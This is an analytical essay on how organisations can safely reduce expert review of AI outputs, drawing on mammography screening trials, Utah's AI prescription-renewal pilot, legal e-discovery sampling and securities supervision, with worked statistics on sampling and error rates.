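MASAI had a non-inferiority design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. The margin was 20%, so the upper end of the confidence interval had to be below 1.20, and it was 1.18. An increase in interval cancers of more than about a fifth is therefore unlikely, but a smaller one is possible. An 18% increase would mean about 32 more interval cancers per 100,000 women screened. A health service has to decide whether 44% fewer readings are worth that risk.

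Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant difference, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The gain in sensitivity should be interpreted with caution, because radiologists found 338 cancers at screening in the AI group and 262 in the control group, yet the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Since random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumours, most of the 76 extra cancers were probably ones that would otherwise have appeared at a later screening round or would never have caused harm. Finding the first kind early may help patients, but patients with the second kind would receive treatment they did not need. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* describes the extra cancers as mostly small and invasive with no spread to the lymph nodes, which makes unnecessary treatment less of a concern but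 does not rule it out.

The trial used one AI product, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. It both removed a reader and gave the remaining one the AI's marks, so the effects of these two changes can't be separated. At least one radiologist read every scan, so the trial offers no evidence about having AI read scans without a radiologist. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

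Another trial, ScreenTrustCAD, compared several ways of reading the same mammograms. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists did, and AI alone found 2% fewer. Both methods were non-inferior to two radiologists.

### The German study

PRAIM, the study by Eisemann and colleagues, was closer to everyday practice than MASAI but is harder to interpret. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The software, which has the CE mark that medical devices need for sale in the EU, tagged 57% of examinations as normal. For the 1.5% that it scored as most suspicious, it raised an alert only after a radiologist had found nothing wrong. It left the rest unmarked. Two radiologists still read every mammogram, and each chose case by case whether to use the software.

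Radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the software and 5.7 when neither did, and recalls were slightly lower with the software. These rates are adjusted; the raw rates were 6.4 and 6.0. The adjustment was necessary because some radiologists had used the AI viewer for examinations tagged normal and then switched to their usual software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. There was no sign of remaining bias in a placebo analysis, but about half of the reported gain depends on the correction. Staff of Vara, the company that makes the software, also co-wrote the study.

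The software had tagged 45 of the 2,881 detected cancers as normal, or one for about every 5,800 normal tags. That count leaves out any cancers that the radiologists also missed, because the paper has no figures on interval cancers. Radiologists may also have looked less hard at images with a normal tag. With the software they found 20 cancers among 154,891 such examinations, and without it they found 25 among 107,164. Automation bias could explain the lower detection rate with the software, but so could chance or the radiologists' choice of cases.

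In PRAIM, radiologists still did all the usual readings. The paper's 57% cut in workload comes from a hypothetical calculation in which nobody reads the examinations tagged normal. In that scenario, the AI group would have had 20 fewer cancers detected and 1,905 fewer recalls, or about 95 recalls avoided for each cancer missed. Its detection rate would still have been well above the control group's, because the alerts led radiologists to 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed.

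The saving in hours would be smaller than 57%. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged normal and 67 seconds on any other, so the normal ones took about 43% of reading time. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports another non-randomised comparison, from Denmark, where the national programme uses AI routinely. Reading fell by 33.5%, while detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women.

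### The British trial

The UK's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) will compare two ways of removing a reading. Its register entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three groups, to which about 30 screening centres will assign whole clinic days at random:

- two experts read every mammogram, as they do now;
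- one expert reads, and AI then takes the place of the second reader;
- AI sorts the mammograms first, and one expert reads those with a low risk of cancer and two read the others. Those with a very high score go to arbitration even if the readers see nothing wrong.

At least one person reads every image in all three groups. The trial will measure the net effect on workload by counting arbitrations and recalls as well as readings. It will also count interval cancers over three years, the gap between screening rounds in the UK, whereas MASAI's follow-up lasted two years.

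EDITH started later than planned. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* gave a start date of April 2025, and the register later gave May 2026. Zhang (2026), in *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验*, cites a University of Cambridge announcement of 23 November 2026 that the trial has begun in Cambridgeshire, the first of 30 planned sites. Nearly 700,000 women are expected to take part. Enrolment will continue until late 2028, so there are no results yet on missed cancers or workload, and the NHS will keep two readers unless the evidence shows that AI-assisted reading is as safe and effective. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

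### Chest X-rays with no radiologist

Makers of chest X-ray software want to go further than any of these trials by having the software report normal X-rays by itself, so that radiologists read only the others. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) estimate that chest X-rays make up about 40% of all diagnostic imaging, so this change could affect many reports.

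*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* (Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 11 studies of such software, only two of which were prospective. The percentages below are calculated from the counts in the review. "Cleared" means the software classified the X-ray as normal.

| Setting | X-rays | Share cleared | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Share of cleared X-rays that were abnormal |
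|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 0.08% |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33% | 0.10% |
| Health screening, South Korea | 5,887 | 42.9% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| General hospital, Singapore | 20,944 | 28.6% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 7.7% |

The Indian system missed a third of all abnormal X-rays and the Emirati one missed about 4%, yet about one cleared X-ray in a thousand was abnormal in each (last column). Few people in either population had an abnormality, so nearly all the X-rays cleared by even a poor system would have been normal. In the Danish hospitals, the software missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, but about one in thirteen of those it cleared was abnormal, because nearly three-quarters of the patients had some abnormality. A hospital therefore needs both figures, measured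 on its own patients, before it can judge such a system.

The Danish result also shows that, to miss almost no abnormal X-rays, the software has to send many normal ones to a radiologist. Nash and colleagues cite studies in which sensitivity rose above 99% but specificity was only 28% to 67%, so radiologists would still have read between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal X-rays.

The most favourable result comes from a Russian study with the same lead author as the review. In live use, the software cleared 54.8% of 575,549 X-rays, and 290 of those it cleared were abnormal. The review reports no false alarms and classes 45% of the X-rays as abnormal, although it puts the usual rate in chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. The study may have counted as abnormal every X-ray that the software passed to a radiologist. If so, the software missed a larger share of the truly abnormal X-rays than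 the 0.1% that the review implies. If 10% of the X-rays were truly abnormal, for example, the 290 misses would be about 0.5% of them.

Experts also disagree about what counts as normal. Old scarring may be unremarkable in an elderly patient with lung disease but worrying in a young one. A radiologist's report covers more than the image. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal. Software given only the X-ray cannot recommend a CT scan based on the patient's smoking history or symptoms.

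In the EU, the company Oxipit has a CE mark for software that autonomously reports chest X-rays showing no abnormality. UK rules on medical radiation require a human to sign the final report, so autonomous reporting was still unlawful there when Nash and colleagues wrote in April 2026. Under the UK's version of Article 22 of the GDPR, patients could also object to a diagnosis made entirely by machine. In a survey that Nash and colleagues cite, 80% of respondents backed the use of AI in radiology but only 5% backed autonomous AI.

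### Why most radiology departments see no saving

Results in ordinary hospital practice have been very different from those in MASAI. In the Royal College of Radiologists' 2025 census, 58% of departments used AI to help interpret images, but most of those saw no change in workload. Every hospital in Northern Ireland used AI, but no clinical director there reported any effect.

The main reason is probably that these tools do not remove a reading. Outside screening, one radiologist usually reads each scan, and the law requires that radiologist's report even if software has already analysed the scan. The radiologist still reads the whole image and then considers the software's output, which may improve accuracy but doesn't save time. In an experiment described in *ESR Essentials*, AI support raised radiologists' sensitivity from 83% to 86%, while reading time hardly changed (146 and 149 seconds).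 Even tools that put urgent scans first mostly reorder the queue, and only 23% of the departments using them reported less work.

Software can also create work, because someone has to resolve its extra findings. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* simulated AI as the second reader on 275,900 mammogram cases. The share of cases that needed arbitration rose from 3.3% to 12.3%. Radiologists' total workload still fell by 30% to 45%, but only because the AI replaced half of the original readings. A department that has one radiologist read each case has no second reading for the software to replace, so resolving disagreements would add to its workload.

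Recalls take more time than disagreements. Hovda and colleagues allow one minute for a reading and an hour for assessing a recalled woman. Replacing one of two readers with AI would save 1,000 minutes per 1,000 women, but about 17 extra recalls would use up that time. A rise in Norway's recall rate from 3.2% to about 4.9% would be enough to cancel the saving. The increase was much smaller in MASAI, where an interim analysis summarised in *Augmentation or erosion* found recall rates of 2.2% with AI and 2.0% without. With the Norwegian timings, the trial's method would save about 880 minutes of reading per 1,000 women and add about 120 minutes of assessments.

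The 44% also applies only to reading screening mammograms, which takes up just 9% of the working time of Norway's breast radiologists. They spend most of the rest on women with symptoms and on other examinations. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would free 4.5% of their time, or about three full-time posts in the whole country. Hovda and colleagues regard this as the largest cut that European guidelines on double reading and the AI Act's requirement for human oversight currently allow. They conclude that the main benefit of AI in screening may be the additional cancers it finds.

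Departments reported the best results from report drafting, their least common use of AI. Just 11% had drafting tools. Only 24% of those said the tools reduced their workload, but the figure for image interpretation was 13%. A drafting tool at least does work that the radiologist would otherwise have to do.

### Where else this could work

Triage saved work in breast screening largely because programmes could drop a second reading. South Korea's screening programme has only one reader per mammogram. Radiologists there found 13.8% more cancers when they used AI, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, but the programme could cut readings only by leaving some mammograms without a human reader. The organisation with 10,000 drafts a month is in a worse position, because it cannot properly check each draft even once.

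The task is also unusually uniform. In the German programme, every woman has the same four images, and the reader decides only whether to recall her, so a score from 1 to 10 means much the same thing for every case. Researchers can also count errors that both the software and the radiologist missed, because biopsies settle most suspicions within weeks and interval cancers reveal many of the misses within two or three years.

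Diabetic eye screening probably comes closest to meeting all these conditions. It uses standard photographs of the retina, patients return regularly, and in some programmes a second person grades part of the images. Bank-fraud alerts meet some of the conditions. The applications follow a fixed form, and the bank will eventually lose money if it accepts a fraudster, but it gets no evidence of its mistake if it turns away a genuine customer. Usually only one analyst looks at each alert, so triage would have to remove the only human check.

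The health plan's refusals are a poor match for the trial. California law requires a clinician to decide each one, patients' records vary enormously, and nobody learns what a refused scan would have shown. The EU's rule on remote identification requires two human checks, so an operator cannot drop one however good the software is. Some audits also get a review by a second partner, but companies' accounts differ far more than mammograms do, and a wrong audit opinion may take years to come to light, if it ever does.

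The required sample size is another obstacle. MASAI needed more than 100,000 women to barely rule out a 20% rise in an error that affects fewer than two in every thousand. A law firm that files a few hundred briefs a year could not run a comparable trial by itself, even if it had a second reader available.

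## Checking a sample, and reducing review in stages

A law firm too small to run a trial can still have its verifiers check a random sample of its AI drafts. This shows how often the AI is wrong, and if the rate is low enough, the firm may decide to check less. Checking a sample removes very few errors. If the organisation with 10,000 drafts a month and a 2% error rate checked only 250 of them, its verifiers could expect to find four of the five errors in the sample, leaving 196 in use. But the check would take only 25 of their 400 hours.

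### What a clean sample establishes

Suppose the verifiers find nothing wrong in 250 drafts. The error rate may still be above zero, because a sample of that size can easily miss rare errors. If the true rate is p, the probability that n randomly chosen drafts contain no errors is

(1 − p)^n.

If the error rate were 1.2%, a sample of 250 drafts would have about a 5% chance of containing no errors, and at any higher rate a clean sample would be even less likely. Statisticians therefore call 1.2% the 95% upper confidence limit. Dividing 3 by the number of clean cases gives nearly the same limit.

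| Clean cases | 95% upper limit on the error rate | Expert time at six minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3.7% | 8 hours |
| 250 | 1.2% | 25 hours |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 100 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 hours |

A single error among the 250 drafts raises the limit to 1.9%.

A clean sample of 250 drafts supports almost the same upper limit on the error rate whether it comes from a batch of 10,000 or a million. Unlike most other remedies, sampling therefore need not take more expert time as volume grows.

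The limit covers only errors that verifiers can find. If they find 80% of errors, a clean sample of 250 supports a limit of 1.2% ÷ 0.8, or 1.5%. The organisation needs seeded errors or a similar test to estimate that percentage. The drafts must also be selected at random from those the organisation means to release, because the first 250 patients to try a new service may be younger or healthier than later ones. The organisation also needs a new sample for each new version of the software.

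### Accepting or rejecting a batch

Acceptance sampling turns a sample into a decision about a whole batch. Harold Dodge and Harry Romig developed it for factory goods at Bell Telephone Laboratories, starting in the 1920s. Under one simple plan, an inspector checks 80 items and accepts the batch if at most one is bad. If two or more are bad, someone checks the entire batch. The probability of acceptance is the chance of finding no bad items plus the chance of finding exactly one:

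(1 − p)^80 + 80 × p × (1 − p)^79.

This plan accepts about 81% of batches with 1% errors, 52% of those with 2%, and 9% of those with 5%. It is no help with rarer errors, since it accepts 94% of batches with 0.5% errors and nearly all of those with 0.1%.

The plan saves time only if some batches are worse than others. If every batch has an error rate of 2%, a bad sample is due to chance, and the rest of that batch is no more likely to contain errors than any other batch. The plan works better if, for example, the organisation divides its 10,000 drafts into ten batches by type of document, and eight have 1% errors while two have 6%. Allowing for the errors that verifiers miss, the plan would then take about 345 hours on average and leave about 100 errors. Checking drafts at random for the full 400 hours would leave 136.

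### Rare errors and the return to full review

Suppose 300 of the 10,000 drafts concern drugs that can kill at the wrong dose. A random sample of 250 would include only seven or eight of these, and even if eight were checked and had no errors, the error rate in that group could still be as high as 31%. Stratified sampling avoids this problem by dividing the drafts into groups and sampling each separately. The verifiers could check all 300 drafts about these drugs and 250 of the others in 55 hours.

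To estimate the overall error rate, the organisation has to weight each group's error rate by its share of the output. If 4% of the dangerous drafts and 1% of the others contain errors, the overall rate is 0.03 × 4% + 0.97 × 1%, or about 1.1%. Pooling all 550 checks would give 2.6%, because the dangerous drafts make up more than half of the checks but only 3% of the output.

Even a good sample can be slow to reveal a new fault. Suppose a software update introduces a mistake into one draft in 200, or 50 drafts a month. Verifiers who check 250 drafts a month and find 80% of errors have a 37% chance of finding none of these mistakes in the first month. An organisation that relies on samples therefore also needs triggers that restore full review, such as a serious complaint, a reported injury or a new software version.

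Utah has written such triggers into its rules for AI systems that start new treatments. A company must report a severe adverse event, critical system failure or data breach within 24 hours, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Its AI then stops acting alone, and physicians review everything again.

### Utah's prescription pilot

In January 2026 Utah launched a pilot in which an AI system made by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions. Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation’s First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* describes it as the first of its kind in the United States. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily suspend a state rule for one company to see whether the rule should change.

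The system covers about 190 common drugs and may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. A patient first proves their identity and photographs the old label or bottle. The system then looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a prescription database, and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in health. If clinical guidelines support a renewal, the system recommends one. If the case is complex or the information conflicts, it sends the request to a physician.

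The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the contract, which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. It withdraws physician review in three phases:

- for the first 250 patients, a physician reviews every decision before the renewal goes to a pharmacy;
- for the next 1,000 patients, the AI sends renewals directly and a physician reviews every decision afterwards;
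- after that, physicians review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives the threshold for advancing as 250 patients, which matches the contract, while other reports gave 250 for each class of drug. The state has since changed the rule. The Office explains that the pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but that each medication group now advances separately after 250 prescriptions within that group. The Office must also approve each group's advance.

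The change makes the evidence much stronger. If 250 prescriptions were spread over 190 drugs, each drug would average little more than one, and common blood-pressure tablets could account for most of the sample. Finding no errors in 250 prescriptions from each group would support an upper limit of 1.2% on every group's error rate, although a rarely used drug could still go almost untested.

Two other pilots in Utah use similar stages. Legion Health's system renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, and a briefing from the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy sets out its targets. Nolla Health's system, which started this autumn, issues new prescriptions for acne creams and gels, and *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes its stages. In England, the AI law firm Garfield also planned to check every document at first and only samples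 later.

| Pilot | Review before release | Review of every case afterwards | Later samples | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | 250 prescriptions in each medication group | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% of renewals, monthly | No figure in the contract |
| Legion Health | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests | Random sample, monthly | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | First 100 patients | 500 patients, daily | Sample, weekly | At least 95% |

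The Nolla target comes from the state's general rules for pilots that start new treatments. Those rules also require the system to have sent every patient with a "hard stop" condition, such as pregnancy, to a physician.

### What the first five months showed

Utah published results in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, before deciding on the other 9%. They considered 69% of the escalations appropriate and 31% overly cautious.

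A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first had questioned. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one of the two physicians found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. This figure is biased in the AI's favor. The second review could turn a disagreement into an agreement but not the reverse, because no second physician looked at the 91% of renewals that the first had approved.

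Neither article gives the number of cases, and Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. If the first physicians reviewed 100 recommended renewals, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 84% to 96%. With 1,000, the range would be 89% to 93%.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the company needs good results to advance. The reviewers also knew what the AI had recommended, so automation bias may have raised the agreement rate. The state has since started an independent evaluation. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, shows that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with each other. This is a fair defence of the 91%, because no system can agree with every physician if physicians disagree among themselves. But that disagreement also makes the agreement rate a poor test of safety. If physicians disagree in roughly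 9% of cases, a dangerous error in 1% of cases would barely change the rate.

The content of each disagreement is more informative. Doctronic rated the potential harm of each one, and about three months into the pilot it had rated none above "minor-to-moderate risk", according to the Office's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the Office judged that its safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

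### The licensing board's objection

In a letter of 20 April 2026, eleven of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on licensing doctors, called for the immediate suspension of the pilot. They complained that the state had told the board about the agreement only afterwards. They also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or look for side effects.

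The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) stated that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and that the pilot therefore already met the normal standard of care. That addresses any claim of immediate danger, but not what happens when physicians stop reviewing every renewal. The American College of Physicians objected mainly on this point, arguing that agreement rates alone do not establish that the tool can safely work without a physician's sign-off.

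The two sides have since set up a joint working group. The pilot was still in its first phase seven months after launch. The Office gives October 2026 as the end of the original term and mentions no extension. Extending the pilot would require a new decision from the state.

### Do the data justify each phase?

The published results do not support ending pre-release review. Doctronic's contract sets no pass mark, so the other pilots' targets are the best available comparison. Doctronic's 91% agreement rate would fail both Legion's 98% target and the 95% target for new treatments. The more generous 97% figure would meet the 95% target but still fail Legion's. Legion's test is far from strict, because a system that physicians would disagree with 3% of the time has about a 13% chance of passing it on 250 requests.

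Review after release saves patients time, but physicians spend just as long because they still look at every case. Fierce Healthcare describes this phase as a check of 10% of cases, but the contract requires all of them. The safety of review after release depends on how quickly physicians do it. If a physician spots a mistake the same afternoon, the pharmacy may not yet have handed over the tablets. In its letter, the state asks only for review "soon after" the prescription goes out.

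Physicians save time only once they check a sample of requests instead of every one. At the current escalation rate, they would handle the 28% of requests that the AI escalates and sample up to a tenth of the other 72%, for a total of up to about 35%. That would save a lot of time, but justifying it would require much better evidence than there is now. If neither physician would have approved 3% of the AI's renewals, about 30 in every 1,000 would go out without a doctor's support. Many of these might be harmless, since the physicians often wanted only a missing test result.

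Cutting overly cautious escalations would save more time. They make up nearly 9% of all requests, more than a 10% sample would. Doctronic's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more. But a retuned system would approve cases that the old one sent to physicians, so the earlier results would no longer apply to it.

The contract's fixed percentage is also a poor way to set the sample size. If the system approved 1,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would contain 50, and the true error rate could be nearly 6% even if reviewers found no errors. If it approved 100,000, a 10% sample would contain 10,000, many more than the state needs for a good estimate. Checking a fixed number of renewals in each medication group would give more useful evidence for the same effort.

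Reviewing a larger sample will not reveal errors that reviewers lack the information to detect. The AI works mainly from the patient's answers and a list of filled prescriptions, and physicians judged the renewals on the information it had gathered. They may not have seen, for example, a blood test showing failing kidneys that was held only in another clinic's records. The Office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) acknowledges that such information matters most in chronic disease, which is what the pilot treats. It still recommends encouraging, rather than requiring, patients to share their records or take a free video appointment, because a strict requirement would exclude many of the people who struggle to see a doctor.

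The memorandum proposes much stricter checks for some drugs. Patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban would answer questions about bleeding before each renewal, see a physician after about 90 days, and need current laboratory results on file. The memorandum also proposes removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, and the state has since done so. These measures make more sense than a single threshold for all 190 drugs. A few hundred clean cases may be enough evidence for an allergy tablet, but an error rate of 1.2% for a blood thinner would mean 12 wrong renewals in every thousand.

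### Sampling the documents that lawyers discard

American lawyers have used samples to check software for more than a decade. In a lawsuit, each side may have to hand over relevant documents from a collection of millions. Lawyers label some of them, and software uses those labels to rank the rest by likely relevance. The lawyers then review the high-ranking documents and discard the others largely unread. To estimate how many relevant documents they missed, they read a random sample of the discarded ones. Practitioners call this check an elusion test.

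Suppose the software discards 900,000 documents, and lawyers find 12 relevant ones in a sample of 2,400 of them. That rate of 0.5% suggests that about 4,500 of the discarded documents are relevant. If the lawyers have already found 45,500 relevant documents, they have about 91% of the total. Allowing for chance in the sample, the true share is probably between 85% and 95%.

The 0.5% means little by itself. If the lawyers had found only 4,500 relevant documents, the same sample would suggest they had missed half. The low share of abnormal scans among those the Indian chest X-ray software cleared was misleading for the same reason.

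In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), a federal magistrate judge in New York approved computer-assisted review of about three million emails under a plan that included checking 2,399 discarded documents. Even if none of those had been relevant, the discarded pile could have contained about 1,250 relevant documents per million. The court could accept this because American rules require a reasonable search whose cost is proportionate to the case. The lawyer signs after a reasonable inquiry and does not promise that the search found everything.

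This is a good precedent for checking what an AI system releases, because the sample comes from documents that no expert would otherwise read. It is a weaker precedent for medicine, because a missed email often duplicates evidence found elsewhere, and the lawyers can hand it over later if it turns up.

### Supervising messages at securities firms

US securities firms, which trade and sell investments for customers, also review some kinds of message without reading every one. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry's self-regulatory body, generally requires a qualified supervisor to approve a message before the firm sends it to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days (Rule 2210). For letters and emails to 25 or fewer, Rule 3110 lets the firm use a risk-based system to decide how much of its routine correspondence to review.

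FINRA's 2007 guidance describes random samples, searches for suspicious words, and combinations of the two. It sets no minimum percentage, but a firm must be able to show that its choice was reasonable. Combining the methods helps because a search for "guaranteed return" finds obvious trouble quickly, while a random sample can reveal misconduct that nobody thought to search for.

The firm must also record who reviewed each message, when, and what action followed if there was a problem. Under Rule 3110, merely opening a message does not count as review.

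A firm can only sample messages it has kept. Since late 2021 US regulators have imposed more than $2 billion in penalties over staff who did business on WhatsApp and other channels that their firms did not record. Those conversations could never appear in a sample of official email, however carefully a supervisor chose it. A hospital would have the same problem if it sampled AI reports from its main system while doctors pasted questions into a chatbot on their phones.

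### The person harmed by an unchecked error

The main objection to all these arrangements is that checking a sample protects the average case but does nothing for the person harmed by an unchecked error, such as a patient given the wrong drug. This is true. If 10,000 renewals contain ten dangerous mistakes, a sample of 250 will most likely contain none of them.

Checking everything has costs too, and other patients bear them. The expert time needed to catch one error is

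L ÷ (p × d).

If each check takes six minutes and reviewers detect 80% of errors, catching one error takes a little over six hours when 2% of drafts contain errors, and 125 hours when 0.1% do. A physician could see several hundred patients in those 125 hours. In the UK's short-staffed radiology departments, spending extra hours on nearly perfect reports would leave other scans unread for longer. Utah's officials make a similar argument about patients who stop taking their medicine because they cannot get a renewal, though the pilot has not yet produced solid evidence that it helps these patients.

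Whether 125 hours is too much depends on the error. It is a long time to spend preventing a month of the wrong allergy tablet, but not long to spend preventing a death. An organisation should therefore keep checking every output where an error could do severe and irreversible harm, and check only a sample where someone can notice and undo a mistake in time.

People whose cases go unchecked also need a way to reach an expert. In Utah, patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can see when a renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to a physician. But these routes help only if somebody suspects a problem, and a patient with failing kidneys but no symptoms would have no reason to ask.

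## Tools that shorten a check, and AI that checks AI

Sampling saves expert time by leaving most drafts unchecked. A better review tool would save time on every check instead. If the organisation with 10,000 drafts a month could cut a check from six minutes to four, its verifiers would cover 6,000 drafts in their 400 hours rather than 4,000. At the same detection rate of 80%, the residual errors would fall from 136 to

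200 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8) = 104.

As with skimming, however, quicker checks may find fewer errors. To catch as many errors as the six-minute checks, verifiers would have to find about 53% of the errors in the drafts they read (0.4 × 0.8 ÷ 0.6). If the quicker tool reduced detection to 45%, 146 errors would remain, even though the organisation would record 50% more checks. Anyone buying such a tool therefore needs to measure how many seeded errors verifiers find with it, as well as how long each check takes.

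### Reviewing an AI's interview with a patient

In *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) tested a review interface for g-AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text but leaves all medical advice to a physician. One part of the system asks about symptoms and history, lists possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to choose between them. Another part screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains a diagnosis or a personal recommendation. After the interview, the system drafts a message to the patient and a SOAP note, which records what the patient reported (subjective), any measurements (objective), the likely diagnoses (assessment) and the plan.

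A physician later opens the note beside the full transcript, makes any needed edits, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The physician and the patient don't have to be online at the same time.

In the study, actors played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, to an early-career primary care physician, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the clinicians were not allowed to give advice. Twenty experienced physicians then reviewed the notes without knowing who had written them, and 19 others rated the results.

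Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 60% of the time physicians had needed for a full text consultation in an earlier study. At that rate, a physician with time for 30 consultations could review 50 cases. Raters judged the overall quality of the reviewed case favourably for 68% of the interviews conducted by g-AMIE, 35% of those conducted by physicians, and 43% of those conducted by nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

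The time saving came from having the AI conduct the patient interview, not from faster review. Reviewing g-AMIE's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes because g-AMIE's were much longer. Some reviewers said in interviews that reading and editing g-AMIE's notes took considerable effort.

The physicians' edits also made the AI's diagnoses worse more often than they improved them (in 22% of scenarios, compared with about 7%). Reviewers did reliably correct details the AI had invented, and their edits improved its recommendations for follow-up. But the raters thought the physician had failed to edit the patient's message appropriately in 43% of cases. Vedadi and colleagues suggest that reviewers and raters may have had different ideas of a good note, and that training could help, since the reviewers had none for this task.

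The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. It used actors instead of patients, and its 60 constructed scenarios do not represent a real clinic. The clinicians were unused to interviewing people without advising them, so the comparison probably understates their ability. The time saving comes from comparing figures from two separate studies. Every author worked for Google or its parent company. No one planted errors in the notes, so the study gives no direct estimate of d.

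*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer version of AMIE with 100 real patients of a Boston clinic, who chatted with it before an urgent-care appointment. This version did tell patients about possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was at risk or badly distressed, but never had to. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Raters who did not know whether they were judging AMIE's work or a physician's rated the diagnoses about equally good, but considered the physicians' treatment plans more practical and cost-effective.

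That is encouraging evidence of safety, although clinic staff had already screened out emergencies and the study excluded pregnant patients and mental-health complaints. The arrangement used more expert hours than ordinary care, because one physician supervised the chat and another clinician still held the full appointment, so the study provides no evidence of saved time. The 40% saving still needs to be tested with real patients.

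### Links, highlights and automatic rules

A verifier spends much of a check looking for evidence. A tool can shorten the search by linking each statement in a draft to the passage it came from, so a clinician who reads "no weakness in the legs" can open the examination note with one click.

Links have two weaknesses. First, the linked passage may not support the statement. Nelson Liu and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that only about three-quarters of the citations in AI search engines' answers supported the sentence they were attached to. Today's systems may do better, but a verifier still learns nothing about a statement from an unopened link. Second, links can't show what the draft leaves out, so they wouldn't have helped the clinician in the MRI example find the missing physiotherapy.

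Other tools highlight the passages most likely to be wrong, but whether this helps depends on how the tool chooses them. In 2023, Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested two kinds of highlights with 30 programmers who were correcting AI-written code. When the highlights marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability, the programmers did no better than with no highlights. When they marked words that a separate model predicted people would need to edit, the programmers finished faster and made more targeted changes.

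Highlighting can also limit what a check finds. If the highlights cover 60% of errors, and hurried verifiers read only the highlighted text and notice 90% of the errors in it, the detection rate is 54%. That is barely above the 53% that a four-minute check must exceed to be an improvement.

Ordinary software can find some errors because spotting them takes no judgement. Suppose the maximum single dose of a drug is 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. For a child who weighs 20 kilograms, the limit is 300 milligrams, so the software rejects a draft prescription for 3,000 milligrams. Software can also add up the figures in a set of accounts, or compare the quotations in a court filing with the published judgments.

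Suppose such rules could find a quarter of the organisation's 200 errors. The software would check all 10,000 drafts and remove 50 errors. The verifiers, still spending six minutes on each of 4,000 drafts, would catch 48 of the other 150, leaving 102. That is slightly fewer than the four-minute check leaves at best, and nobody has to read faster.

These checks are reliable only if the data behind them is correct and complete. If a nurse wrote down the child's weight in pounds and the software read it as kilograms, the limit would be 660 milligrams, and a double dose would pass. Similarly, accounts can add up even when a large debt has been left out.

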